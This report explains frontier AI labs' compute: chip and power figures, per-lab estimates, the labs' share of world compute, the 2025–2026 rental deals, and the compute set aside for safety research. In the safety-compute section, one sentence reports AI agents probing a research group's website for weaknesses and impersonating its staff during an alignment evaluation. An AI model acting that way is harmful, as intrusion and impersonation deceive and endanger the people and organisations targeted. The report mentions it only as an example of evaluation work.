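# Compute limits on frontier AI development and the resources labs give to safety research

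## What is compute, and what do AI labs use it for?

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. One can measure it as a stock, the number of chips in operation on a given day, or as use, in chip-hours, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours. Frontier labs, the companies or divisions that train the most capable general AI models, need most of it. In the United States these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). How fast a lab can add compute depends on data centres, electricity, chips and money. Whichever is in shortest supply is the binding constraint, meaning that it sets the pace and more of the others would not help. Each lab must divide its chips among serving customers, building stronger models and supporting research on making models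 safer.

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at the same time. The main kinds are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from video-game hardware), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Engineers rate them in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the 2022 price of Nvidia's H100 as $34,000. A chip of this class draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven.

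An AI data centre is a group of neighbouring buildings full of such chips, under one owner or operator. The chips sit close together in racks so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data centre usually draws, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and chillers or cooling towers outside release the heat. The electricity comes from the public grid, from on-site generators (usually gas turbines), or from both.

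In training, a model learns patterns from data. A training run is one execution of that process on a block of chips. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier run at about 10²⁶ operations. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, for customers or inside the lab. One chatbot answer takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, so by these figures a training run takes about as many operations as a trillion answers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would finish 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks, using about 56 million chip-hours.

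### From megawatts to chips

Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, or how many. Some disclose their power capacity, and outsiders can estimate it from permits for backup generators and satellite images of cooling equipment. Power is also a practical limit, since chips sit unused without electricity. This is why announcements quote capacity in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts).

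A data centre's capacity in gigawatts can refer to IT power, which covers the servers and the network, or facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power. The 99 data centres in its database together have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. At a site with 40% overhead, a gigawatt of facility power leaves about 0.7 GW for the servers and the network.

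To compare fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66.

Converting power into a number of chips starts with the electricity a server needs per chip, which is 1,275 watts for an H100. This is more than the chip itself draws because the server also holds memory, ordinary processors and networking. Multiplying by 1.14 to cover the remaining IT equipment gives 1,453 watts, so a megawatt of IT power runs about 688 H100s. The same calculation for the GB200 gives 2,090 watts per chip, or about 478 chips per megawatt. Each of these chips counts as 2.53 H100s, so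 a megawatt runs about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's fleet includes several generations of chips. The company rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. On that assumption, OpenAI had about three H100-generation chips for every two GB200-generation chips at the end of 2025. That mix provides about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts would hold about 1.8 million. The full model, which also includes older A100 chips and allows for uncertainty in its inputs, gives a median of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

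Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the estimates for the three year-ends for which OpenAI has disclosed its power. The last column is the ratio of the two figures.

| End of year | Power (disclosed) | H100-equivalents (estimated) | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917,000 |

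Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, electrical power grew 9.5-fold and computing power about 17-fold, so each gigawatt supported nearly twice as much computing by the end. Better hardware accounts for the difference. Epoch AI reports that leading chips do roughly 40% more work per watt each year. A whole fleet improves more slowly because old chips stay in service.

The last column is less certain than it looks, though. The chip counts are derived from the power figures, so the gain per gigawatt reflects Nvidia's sales, not a direct count of OpenAI's chips. Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI was quoting facility power, which would put the 2025 count at just over one million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million for the end of that year, which offers some support for the power-based count. The two methods agree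 less well for the end of 2024, for which the cloud bill gives 506,000.

H100-equivalents are also an incomplete measure, because they count peak arithmetic and ignore memory and the links between chips, both of which matter a great deal for inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A lab's ability to serve customers can therefore grow much faster than its chip count.

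### Who owns the chips and who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, mainly because buying it would cost so much. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre, including chips, at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would cost around $72 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest labs are planning infrastructure that costs far more than they earn in profit. Renting spreads that cost over years and leaves the construction to other companies.

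Google's and Meta's AI labs mostly use chips that their parent companies own, because both companies were already rich and already needed data centres for search, advertising and recommendations. SpaceXAI likewise mostly uses chips owned by SpaceX. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025.

A chip's owner and its user are often different companies, which matters when counting each lab's compute. Google owned an estimated 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. Google DeepMind used perhaps half of those, though Epoch AI says the true fraction could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The rest went to Google's other products and to cloud customers, including Anthropic. SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, but Anthropic agreed in May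 2026 to rent all of it, so its chips should be counted in Anthropic's total rather than SpaceXAI's.

Some compute is hard to assign to a single company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. It is reasonable to leave these chips out of OpenAI's total, because OpenAI probably could not move them to research.

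Timing also causes confusion. Contracted capacity is what a lab has agreed to rent or buy, and much of it may not exist yet. Operating capacity is built, powered and running the lab's work. Epoch AI assumes that chips typically take between six weeks and six months to come into service after delivery.

### What the chips do

Customer inference is the use the public sees. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds, while agents that write software use far more. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and about half to research and development.

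Capability research covers the experiments, data work and training meant to make models more capable. Only a small share of its compute goes to the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to those final runs. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, synthetic data (text that models generate for other models to learn from), basic research and models that were never released. Final runs also took a small share at two much smaller Chinese companies, an estimated 23% of the total at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The $5 billion presumably includes whatever OpenAI spent on compute for safety research that year, since the estimate does not separate it.

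Safety research is work meant to make models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and testing for dangerous capabilities. Safety compute is the compute used for this research. In one example from outside the labs, Epoch AI reported that AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during an alignment evaluation by the company Trajectory Labs in October 2026. Tests like this consist largely of inference, since someone sets agents a task and watches what they do, and every step the agents take uses chips. Inference is also used in product and capability work, so no one could tell its purpose from a log of hardware activity.

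Safeguards are the misuse filters and monitors that run alongside models in use, and safeguard compute is separate from safety compute. OpenAI checks outputs in fields such as biology with small, fast classifiers, which pass doubtful cases to a slower model called Safety Reasoner. When it introduced its gpt-oss-safeguard models, OpenAI disclosed that such safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. This compute protects products and grows with their traffic, so counting it as research compute would greatly overstate how much research OpenAI does.

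The remaining capacity is idle or spare. The data centres in Epoch AI's database typically draw 60 to 80% of their maximum power on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Research probably leaves chips idle more often than final training runs do, since chips wait between experiments, jobs fail and people stop to debug. Some nominally spare capacity is therefore unavailable for other work. A lab could also free chips through pacing, which means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable models.

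### Money, staff and compute

A lab's "safety budget" can mean the money it spends on safety research, the number of people who do it, or the compute they use for it. These are different quantities, but people quote them as if they were interchangeable. Safety compute is usually measured as the safety share, which is safety compute divided by all the compute the lab uses.

Suppose a lab with a million H100-equivalents employs 100 safety researchers at $1 million a year each and gives them 1% of its chips. Their pay comes to $100 million a year, and their 10,000 H100-equivalents, at $2 an hour each, cost about $175 million. If the lab then hires another 100 safety researchers and changes nothing else, its safety staff doubles and its safety spending rises by about a third, but safety research still gets 1% of the chips, and each researcher has half as many as before.

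Spending is a poor guide to compute, even for research as a whole. OpenAI had about $19 billion in research and development expenses in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that only around $8 billion of that went to compute. A dollar also buys more compute at some labs than at others. Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's margin, so Google DeepMind may get an H100-equivalent for less than half of what a lab pays to rent Nvidia hardware. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind spent the same amount on safety, Google DeepMind could have twice as much safety compute.

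When a lab's total compute grows, a safety team's share of it can fall even if the team keeps the same amount and nobody makes a decision about safety. OpenAI's fleet grew from an estimated 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025. A hypothetical safety team that had 5,000 of them all year would have gone from 1.3% of the fleet to 0.3%.

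## How much compute do the leading labs have?

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American labs probably each had between 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For each lab, it gives a median and a range with a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, Dec 2024 (estimated) | H100-equivalents, Dec 2025 (estimated) | 90% interval, Dec 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
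|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, times an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Power estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, times an assumed share |
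| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chip counts disclosed by SpaceX |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. SpaceXAI was probably fifth, and a slightly different run of Epoch AI's model gives it 635,000. The five medians add up to about 1.5 million for 2024 and 6.1 million for 2025, so the group roughly quadrupled its compute in a year. Anthropic seems to have grown fastest, almost sixfold. But Epoch AI based its 2024 figure on cloud spending and its 2025 figure on power, so part of the apparent growth could come from the change of method.

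### How Epoch AI made the estimates

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. That capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 GW, while its computing power about quadrupled.

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity because it was using its compute lead as a selling point, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half of the power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less computing per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. The fleet then averages 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which gives the median estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

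Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held another 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, so it is hard to believe that Anthropic's total compute was far below Epoch AI's interval. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo puts its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI does not choose between these explanations.

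The comparison between the two companies is also slightly uneven. Epoch AI's Anthropic count includes the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them. These chips are perhaps 10% of Anthropic's total. Epoch AI's OpenAI count leaves out the equivalent Microsoft chips.

The estimate for SpaceXAI needs the fewest assumptions, because SpaceX has stated how many chips it installed at its two Colossus data centres near Memphis. Those chips come to 554,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented chips. The main doubt is about a second batch of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2. Epoch AI gives a one in three chance that any of them were running by the end of December.

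Compute is much harder to estimate for Google's and Meta's AI labs, because outsiders know roughly how many chips each company bought but not how many its lab gets. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Google DeepMind's models used 35% of that half, mainly to serve business customers, and 57% of the other half. That adds up to 46% of the 3.4 million H100-equivalents Google had running, or 1.58 million. But the 57% could be anything from 40% to 81%.

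The evidence for how Google splits its compute is indirect. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 under a heading that mostly covers shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's research and development expenses. This suggests that Google DeepMind gets a lot of compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training at Google DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's compute. That is difficult to reconcile with half going to Google Cloud, because only about 10% would be left for answering consumers' queries, advertising, maps and Google's other uses of AI.

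Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps three quarters were running. Epoch AI assigns about half of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs. The rest run the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. The evidence for an even split includes offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls its range of 33 to 80% "pretty rough". Better data on chip purchases would barely narrow the Google and Meta intervals, because only the companies can say how they divide their chips. They might also disagree about whether some uses, such as a video generator, count as frontier AI.

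### What is known about late 2026

Nobody has published a comparable set of figures for late 2026. Epoch AI last updated the lab estimates in *Leading AI companies* on September 9, but they stop at December 2025. The newer evidence consists of spending figures, forecasts and partial chip counts.

Anthropic has disclosed the most about its spending. According to its share prospectus, compute cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). However, $5 billion of the third quarter's $9.9 billion was for short-term compute, which costs much more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*,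 2026).

Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter, or roughly $1.20 an hour for each of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Google recently agreed to pay SpaceX about $4.50 an hour for similar capacity. If Anthropic paid $4.50 for its short-term compute and $1.20 for the rest, its third-quarter spending would have covered about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Its fleet would then have doubled since the first quarter, while its spending more than tripled. Epoch AI can identify about 480,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic added in the first half of the year, from Colossus 1 and the Indiana campus, which would bring its total to at least 1.7 million.

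OpenAI has not disclosed its power capacity for 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's fleet will more than triple, which would put it above 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of December.

Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That forecast looks ambitious because Anthropic, at its 2025 efficiency, would need more than 4 million H100-equivalents to use 5 GW, nearly double the illustrative third-quarter figure.

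OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, but that may change. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) describes discussions at the company about revising its expectations after candidates who favour restricting data centres won seats in November.

SpaceX disclosed 1.0 GW of capacity as of March 31, 2026. By mid-2026 its Colossus sites held an estimated 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but its own lab does not get all of them. Subtracting Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, leaves about 1.1 million. Google's rental, which was due to begin in October, reduces that to about 0.8 million, unless SpaceX has added chips since. Anthropic also rents an unknown part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 alone will reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027.

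Google and Meta have not said how much compute their labs have in total. Google said in February that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2026, about the same share as before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter. That is more compute than Google DeepMind had at the end of 2025, but some TPUs go to Anthropic and other customers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised its lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but one can't calculate a total from that without knowing whom Meta counts as a researcher.

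Contracted capacity is far larger than any of these figures. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That site is more than five times the capacity OpenAI had running at the end of 2025.

### The labs' share of the world's compute

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

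The medians for the five labs total 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. With the longer delay, fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would also be running, so the five would have roughly 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute therefore holds under either assumption, though only narrowly under the second. OpenAI alone used an estimated 10 to 15%. The compute not used by the five labs runs recommender systems, image and video generators, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), smaller developers' products, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

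### How long can the labs outgrow everyone else?

The largest labs use only part of the world's compute, so they can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. Epoch AI calls the part they don't yet use their headroom, and illustrates how quickly it could run out. Suppose two labs, in practice OpenAI and Anthropic, together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year, so after *t* years it is 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

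The table follows this example year by year. The last column compares how much compute the labs and the world add. A lab that quadruples its fleet adds three times what it had, while the world adds twice what it had, so the two labs need a share of the year's new chips that is one and a half times their current share of the world's compute.

| Years elapsed | The two labs' share (illustrative) | Share of the next year's new chips they need |
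|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 53% |
| 3 | 47% | 71% |
| 4 | 63% | 95% |
| 5 | 84% | 126% |

In this example, the leading labs' share of the world's compute doubles in about 2.4 years and passes 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year. During the fifth year they would need nearly every new chip in the world. To quadruple their compute again in the sixth, they would need more chips than the world adds, and even taking over everyone else's old chips would not be enough. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock, at most threefold a year.

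The starting share is reasonable. Epoch AI put the two labs' share at 15 to 20% at the end of 2025, and its later medians give 18% of 16 million. A lower starting share would delay the limit a little but wouldn't change the doubling time, which depends only on the ratio between the two growth rates.

Those growth rates are less certain. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, but Jason Li has since measured 2.6-fold growth over a year in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continues, growth in the total stock will settle at the same rate. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year and the two labs' compute still quadruples, their share will double in 1.6 years instead of 2.4.

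The growth of the labs' computing power may slow as well. If OpenAI's "low double-digit" forecast means 12 GW at the end of 2027, its power will grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025. With chips improving by 40% per watt each year, its computing power would grow about 3.5-fold a year. If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, OpenAI's share would double every 2.3 years, almost the same as in the original example. Both of Epoch AI's growth rates could therefore be too high without changing the timing much.

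Epoch AI's example also roughly matches an earlier forecast made by a different method. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 and based on an analysis of the chip supply chain, projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027 and that the largest two or three companies would each have 15 to 20% of them. In the example, the two labs together have 36% after two years, or 18% each if they are the same size.

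The assumption that nobody else competes for the headroom is more doubtful. The five labs together quadrupled their compute in 2025. If they start with 38% of the world's compute and keep growing at that rate while the world's stock triples each year, they will need all of the world's new chips within about two years.

A lab can also take over chips that someone else is already using, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. This gives the lab more compute without any increase in chip production, but owners have committed much of the world's capacity under long contracts, so the supply of such chips is limited.

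The example is least realistic in its later years. Tripling every year for five years would multiply the world's stock of computing power by 243. Even if chips' performance per watt improved by 40% a year, this would take about 45 times as much electricity. Growth in the world's stock will probably slow before then, which would make the labs slow down sooner unless their growth falls by as much. Progress would continue despite slower growth, since a lab can train new models on a fleet of constant size, and replacing old chips still adds computing power.

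### China's leading labs

No comparable estimates exist for Chinese labs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American companies so far, partly because its researchers know the American industry better, but they believe the five labs in the table had more compute than any others in 2025 and 2026. Revenue also suggests that Chinese labs have less compute. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That figure can't be used to estimate their relative compute, because Chinese companies also use AI to support their cloud and advertising businesses, and they release open-weight models that others can run on their own chips.

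The gap in capability is smaller than the gap in revenue. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

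## What have the recent capacity deals secured?

Much of the capacity that frontier labs contracted for in 2025 and 2026 is not running yet. In many of these deals, a lab has agreed to rent chips that another company still has to finance, buy and install. One example is Anthropic's agreement with Nscale, a London company that builds data centres and rents out the chips in them. Both companies later filed to sell shares, so each had to disclose some of the terms.

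### Anthropic's agreement with Nscale

In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay a reported $45 billion over six years for about 460 MW of capacity at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia. According to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nscale will install Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the GB200, in the first of three buildings. The chips should start running in late 2027, and the finished campus would have about 1.35 GW. These details came from people at the two companies, and an Nscale spokesperson could not confirm them, according to *Reports* (Kobie, 2026). In September, Nscale's prospectus listed the deal's value as up to $44.6 billion.

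Nscale has to build the data centre before it can collect rent, but it had no committed financing for the Anthropic project when it filed its prospectus, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). The company had lost $1.02 billion in the first half of the year on revenue of $140.6 million. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes only a "best efforts" duty to obtain financing. Nscale must therefore try to raise the money, but Anthropic has no guarantee that Nscale will succeed.

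Until the chips arrive, Nscale and its backers carry the risk of cost overruns, and Anthropic risks not having capacity it had planned on. After that, Nscale's main risk is that Anthropic can't keep paying. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the value of Nscale's contracts, so Nscale could not easily absorb the loss of either.

The rent is $7.5 billion a year, or about $16 million per megawatt-year (a megawatt of capacity for one year). According to planning documents, the whole campus costs about $71 billion, including an on-site power plant and $47 billion of chips. Anthropic is renting about a third of the campus, which represents roughly $24 billion of that cost. At this rate, the rent would cover the cost of Anthropic's share in a little over three years, before interest and running costs.

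Neither company has disclosed how many chips the building will hold. If each chip needed as much power as a GB200, 460 MW of IT power would run about 220,000 chips, or about 160,000 if the 460 MW is facility power with 40% overhead. Nscale's contracts allow a rough check of these estimates. They cover 461,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026), and Anthropic's agreement makes up 43% of their value, so a proportional share would be about 200,000 chips.

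If Vera Rubin chips do twice as much work per watt as the GB200, in line with two years of improvement at 40% a year, the building would hold between 0.8 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is not far below Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic would pay about $0.80 to $1.10 an hour for each H100-equivalent. These chip figures are illustrative and depend most on the assumption about Vera Rubin's efficiency.

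### The rental of Colossus

Anthropic's May 2026 agreement with SpaceX had almost the same headline price, but the chips, at Colossus 1, were already installed. Anthropic announced that it would use the site's full capacity of more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity ramped up, according to SpaceX's May 20 prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

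SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that the rental covered about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and that neither party could give notice during the first three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these details with later filings. Anthropic would pay around $45 billion over the full term, but it could have left after about six months, having paid less than $7.5 billion.

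Anthropic paid more for chips that were available quickly. At the full rate of $15 billion a year for 325,000 chips, it was paying about $46,000 per chip per year, compared with roughly $38,000 for Nscale's newer and much faster chips. The price per megawatt is harder to work out because SpaceX did not state the power of the Colossus 2 portion. If the chips in that portion use 1.4 to 2.1 kilowatts each, Anthropic was paying $29 to $34 million per megawatt-year, about twice Nscale's price.

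The short notice period also let SpaceX take the chips back. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The company told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models.

By October the two companies had enlarged the arrangement and made it harder to leave. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December, and up to $120.5 billion in total by sometime in 2029. The earliest either company can give notice is January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. If both agreements ended as early as possible, Anthropic would owe at most about $25 billion for the months from October 2026, even if it paid the full rate throughout.

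### The main deals of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts work differently from both of these rentals. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum spending at $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

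Broadcom supplies TPU capacity through equipment leases, which a draft of Anthropic's prospectus put at $161.2 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a related arrangement in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been raising about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to buy these chips itself, but it will have to pay rent on them for years.

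In July 2025 OpenAI agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 GW of capacity, a deal the Wall Street Journal later valued at about $300 billion over roughly five years. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon. Meta rents some capacity in addition to the chips it owns, and CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Meta would pay it up to $14.2 billion through 2031.

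SpaceX's AI division had capital expenditures of $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. Google has also become a customer, agreeing to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

In the table, the capacities for the Amazon and Broadcom deals come from inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The prices come from company filings or announcements unless marked as reported. The 2025 entries for OpenAI and Meta show the terms as first announced, which the companies may have changed since. A dash marks a missing figure.

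| Lab and supplier | Capacity | Price | Term | Planned start | Operating now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Riot Platforms | 191 MW | $9.1B (reported) | — | — | — |
| Anthropic, Nscale | 460 MW (reported) | Up to $44.6B | 6 years | Late 2027 | None |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | Over 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus 2 | Up to $120.5B | Into 2029, with early exit | May 2026 | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 |
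| Anthropic, Microsoft | — | At least $44.9B | To June 2033 | November 2026 | — |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW of TPUs | — | To 2031 | 2027 | None |
| Anthropic, Google cloud | — | At least $121.3B | To July 2033 | April 2026 | Some, amount unknown |
| Anthropic, Amazon | Up to 5 GW | At least $110.0B | To April 2036 | May 2026 | Some, amount unknown |
| OpenAI, Amazon | — | $38B | 7 years | November 2025 | — |
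| OpenAI, Oracle | 4.5 GW | About $300B (reported) | About 5 years | 2027 | — |
| OpenAI, SB Energy | 10 GW | — | — | — | — |
| Google, SpaceX | — | About $30.4B | To June 2029 | October 2026 | — |
| Meta, CoreWeave | — | Up to $14.2B | To 2031 | — | — |
| SpaceXAI, own sites | 1.0 GW in March 2026 | $20.5B of capital spending since January 2025 | Owned | Running | 1.0 GW in March 2026, before rentals |

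Dividing the prices in this table by the capacities can be misleading. The minimum in Amazon's deal averages $11 billion a year, which for 5 GW would be only $2.2 million per megawatt-year, about a seventh of Nscale's price. Amazon's chips are cheaper, but probably not by that much. More likely, Anthropic will spend well above the minimum or have far less than 5 GW for much of the ten years.

### What the totals count

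In September 2026, the technology news outlet The Information added up Anthropic's deals in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. It counted 14.8 GW signed since October 2025, of which Google and Amazon are to supply 11 GW, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). An unnamed source said that Anthropic had reserved another 1 to 2 GW before October 2025. The count may also omit deals that were never made public.

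Later that month, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that gave a total of at least $518 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. This total and the earlier one cover different contracts, so neither confirms the other. The draft's total covers six suppliers: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX's AI business and the chip maker AMD. It does not include Nscale. Anthropic described about 80% of the sum as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined share of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom.

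When Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, the table of obligations was still blank, so journalists added up the individual contracts and reached different totals depending on what they included.

| Date in 2026 | Total for Anthropic | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| September | About $517B | Deals that The Information identified since October 2025 |
| September 29 | At least $518B | Six suppliers in the draft prospectus |
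| October 26 | $542B to $567B | Forlini's count of compute contracts, including later TPU deliveries |
| October 26 | Up to $750B | A wider count by Fortune that includes chip leases |
| November 10 | $900.9B | Anthropic's own total of purchase and lease obligations |

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the wider count of $750 billion. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gave an earlier breakdown of the same total, which included up to $150 billion still under negotiation. Anthropic's November total leaves out the TPU capacity it expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, for which it estimates it will pay $125 to $150 billion.

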